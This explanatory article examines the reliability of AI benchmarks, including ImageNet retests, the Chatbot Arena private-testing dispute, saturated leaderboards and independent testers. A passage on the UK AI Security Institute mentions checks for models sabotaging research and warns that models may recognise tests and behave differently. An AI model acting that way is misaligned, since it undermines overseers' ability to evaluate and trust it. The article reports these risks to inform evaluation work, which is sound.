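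Few developers would be so crude, but a team that tries hundreds of versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score uses the same kind of information. We might therefore expect popular benchmarks to become less reliable with use. The best-known check involved ImageNet, a collection of photographs that software must sort into categories. After researchers had competed on it for almost ten years, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) collected 10,000 new photographs by the original method and retested old and new models.

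| Model | Original photographs | New photographs | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1st to 3rd |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4th to 1st |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21st to 21st |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64th to 64th |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs, the equivalent of about five years of progress, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Chance couldn't explain the fall, because a test on 10,000 photographs is accurate to within about one point. The best models, which were mostly newer, lost slightly less than the others. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since their developers had the most earlier results on the old photographs to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. When the researchers used only the easiest new photographs, the models recovered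 almost all of their original accuracy.

So the ranking stayed largely intact after nearly a decade of competition, except that some nearly tied models at the top changed places. Similar results on other image collections led Moritz Hardt to argue, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that rankings are the main contribution of benchmarks to science, because they often carry over from one dataset to another even though scores don't.

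### Giving every language model the same preparation

Hardt doubts that language model rankings are as stable as ImageNet rankings were. In the ImageNet era, researchers typically trained their models on the benchmark's own training photographs, so no model had a head start. Language model developers each use their own training data, so a worse model that ranks higher "may have simply crammed better for the test".

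Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the effect of this uneven preparation. They first tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average. They then trained every model on practice questions for each benchmark and tested again. The average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of model pairs, with improvement in 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

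Zhang and colleagues respond to the objection that the extra training itself made the models' rankings more alike. They report that, among models without chat training, those better at predicting text before the extra training tended to get better results after it. This suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks, which sceptics cite against any overall ranking, comes from uneven practice rather than real differences in what the models can do.

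The method is expensive, however. It produced 1,464 separately trained models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably far larger. A tester also needs to be able to train each model, which the developer may not allow. The results show a model's potential after training, so a company that plans to use a model as sold should care more about the ordinary score, even if some of it comes from cramming.

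Many benchmarks have no suitable practice questions, and different practice sets can give different results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) instead trained each model on one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. They tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and several versions that other researchers had trained to reason better. In published scores, those versions led the original by about 27 points on average. After equal preparation, the gap almost disappeared, though one family of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead.

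### Private trials on the Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. Its organisers, LMArena, combine the votes into a score for each model, like a chess rating. Because the questions come from users and keep changing, a developer can't simply memorise them. Developers can still gain an advantage in other ways, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

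LMArena let developers test unreleased models under false names, and published scores only for models that became public. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. A developer who tests many versions can release the one that scores best, but part of that score is luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

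LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the difference between the copies is within the margin of error. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can hide results can publish only the highest score. Each score had a standard error of about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would typically have scored about 20 points above their average.

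The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, though elsewhere in the paper they report about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual rating scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of votes against its rival, and a 50-point lead raises that to about 57%.

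LMArena's figure includes only the effect of luck, which shrinks as new votes come in. The simulation's figure also includes real differences between versions, and LMArena fairly objects that the researchers chose the size of those differences. LMArena sees nothing wrong with a developer using the Arena to find its best model. But "best" here means the model that Arena voters like most, and a developer with 27 tries has a better chance of finding it than a developer with one. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't calculate how much Meta actually gained.

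LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that its policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic groups and suspect that only some developers knew about the option. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the Arena, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

Developers also learn from the questions that Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, shared 29.7%. LMArena disputes a related claim that open models had only 8.8%, and puts the figure at 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about whether "open" includes open-weight models. Singh and colleagues put the share for fully open-source models at 8.9%, and adding the open-weight models brings the total to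 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model with and without it. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The result is still good evidence that training on one kind of question can raise a model's score without making the model better in general.

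Customers may not get the model that earned the score. When Meta's Maverick took second place in April 2025, users who tried it were disappointed. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to cap private tests at, for example, three at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes would remove the luck from a score, but a developer that tested more models would still have had more chances to find a strong one. Publishing every score would let readers see that advantage, though developers might then keep unfinished models off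 the Arena.

### When the best models all score near 100%

Even if no developer games it, a benchmark stops separating the best models once they get almost everything right. If two models score 99% and 98% on 500 questions, they differ by five questions, and a few mistakes in the answer key could decide which one ranks higher. On one programming benchmark run by the testing company Vals AI, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both have perfect scores.

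Organisers usually respond with harder questions. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a benchmark of professional work on which the best model scores 12%. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a test this hard may not separate weaker models, which could all score close to zero. Writing good questions is also getting harder. Lambert (2026) says in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer recipe for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful tests at the frontier.

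Sometimes a stricter scoring rule is enough to separate models that score almost the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on Google DeepMind's benchmark of the same name, which consists of easy questions in groups of four close variants. All 12 scored at least 98.5% when they needed to succeed only once in several tries, but scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

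### What the remedies cost

Each of these failures has a remedy, but the remedies make a benchmark more expensive or less informative in other ways.

| Failure | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Questions leak into training data | Keep the questions secret | Outsiders can't check the questions or the answer key |
| Secret questions reach developers through repeated testing | Write new questions for each round | Constant expense, and scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable |
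| Developers fit models to the test | Limit submissions, and use a final set of questions once | Developers get less feedback, and a technical fault can ruin an entry |
| Developers show only their best version | Publish every result | Developers may test fewer unfinished models |
| The best models all score near 100% | Replace the test with a numbered new version | Organisers have to rerun the older models |

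Secrecy has the most worrying drawback, because readers have to trust the organisers to find a benchmark's mistakes. Outsiders found the blank answers in HELM's records and the reference solutions that failed their own tests only because they could inspect the material.

Organisers can limit this loss by publishing each set of questions when they retire it. Outsiders could then check the old questions and models' scores on them while the current questions stayed secret. A mistake might go unnoticed for a year but would come out eventually. The organisers would have to keep writing questions of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive for subjects that only a few experts understand.

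### Who tests the models now

By late 2026, several organisations were running models themselves instead of collecting developers' claims. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index of nine tests covering office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Five of the tests are private and together carry 60% of the weight. Artificial Analysis runs most of the smaller tests three or five times to reduce the effect of chance, and publishes its weights and many of its prompts. It has also retired at least 14 tests or versions of tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The index has a version number, currently 5.0, so readers can tell that a score on version 4 isn't comparable with one on version 5.

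Vals AI also runs all its own tests and reports what they cost. According to Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, the leading models on its index in early October were:

| Model | Score | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.90% | $15.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.04% | $21.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.97% | $32.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.83% | $28.71 |

Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score and the lowest cost of the four, so a buyer who accepted the choice of tasks wouldn't have to weigh score against cost. But the top three scores are within two points of one another, and newer models have since come out.

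Both testers are companies, and AI developers are potential customers. Vals AI has also made four search companies partners in its benchmark of web search tools. The benchmark tests each search tool on the same private set of legal and financial tasks, with the same model and harness. This is a good design, though readers would want to know whether partners pay and whether they can withdraw after a bad result.

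OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI now also has a version made up of open problems, whose answers can't leak because nobody knows them. However, once a model has solved a problem and the solution is public, that problem is useless for later comparisons, and checking a new proof can take much more work than checking a number.

The harness is still a problem for independent testers. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in the organisers' neutral harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. As with developers' recommended settings, publishing both figures is useful as long as nobody compares one model's score in its developer's harness with another model's score in the neutral one.

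Governments have less reason to please developers. Public money pays for NIST's voluntary programme and for the UK's AI Security Institute, which studies risks as well as abilities. The institute uses its own scenarios and scaffolding to check, for example, whether models sabotage research they are supposed to help with. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The institute therefore collected records of real use to find out whether models suspect a test because of the task itself or because the test environment looks artificial. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't solve this, since a model can notice that a situation is artificial without having seen it before.

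### A developer's test that a rival won

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on November 24, 2026, and ran it on 18 models, including its own. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Developers rarely publish a test of their own that a rival wins, so the result deserves more trust than if a Google model had led.

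It doesn't prove that the test is neutral, though. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If a developer's new models share weaknesses with its old ones, this rule would have selected more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models than questions that are hard for OpenAI's, and Google may have accidentally put its own model at a disadvantage. Adding more OpenAI models to the panel, or choosing questions without using any model's answers, would show whether this matters.

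The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups, so a score of 92.4% means GPT-6.2 Astra fell short on about ten groups. The standard error is about two points, so a small lead over the next model could easily be due to chance.

Google DeepMind has published about a fifth of the questions, which lets outsiders judge their quality. It keeps the rest secret, so rivals have to trust it not to train on them. An independent organisation could hold the secret questions and run future rounds. To find new questions, Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes in a three-week public contest for tasks that leading models still fail, according to Rojas's *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. This is cheap, but the contest has the same weakness as the original rule if entrants look for failures mainly in one company's models.

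### Getting every model into the test

A tester can't rank a model that it can't run. Some developers keep their strongest models to themselves, and others offer access only in certain countries or to selected customers. Companies can also decline to take part, as 17 of the 25 invited to the London eye-screening test did. Cost excludes models too. Vals AI paid $32.14 per test for Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, a thousand tests would cost about $32,000, and running them five times would cost about $160,000.

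Contracts can also keep results secret. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist David DeWitt and colleagues published a comparison of database software in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle then barred customers from publishing test results without its permission, and other software companies adopted similar terms, known as DeWitt clauses. An AI company could use such a clause to let buyers test its model but not share the results. A fairer clause would let testers publish if they disclose enough for others to repeat the test, making the contract a small reporting standard.

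Supporters of independent testing often point to Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Participation is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings sell cars. Some of them at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has made its tests harder several times since then, and it tells buyers not to compare ratings from different periods.

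The precedent shows that a voluntary test can become hard to refuse once buyers expect a rating. But crash testers have two advantages over AI testers. They can buy a car and test it without the manufacturer's help, and the car stays the same afterwards. A developer can change a model on its servers the day after a test, so AI testers would have to repeat part of the test on the version that customers use. Publishing the procedure in advance is also less of a problem for crash tests. A manufacturer that strengthens a car to pass has usually made it safer in similar crashes, but a model that has memorised the answers to 500 test questions may be no better at answering new ones.

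Large customers, unlike most individual buyers, can make a developer submit to a test. A government department or a hospital group could refuse to consider any model without a recent independent result, and could insist on a contract that lets it publish its own tests.
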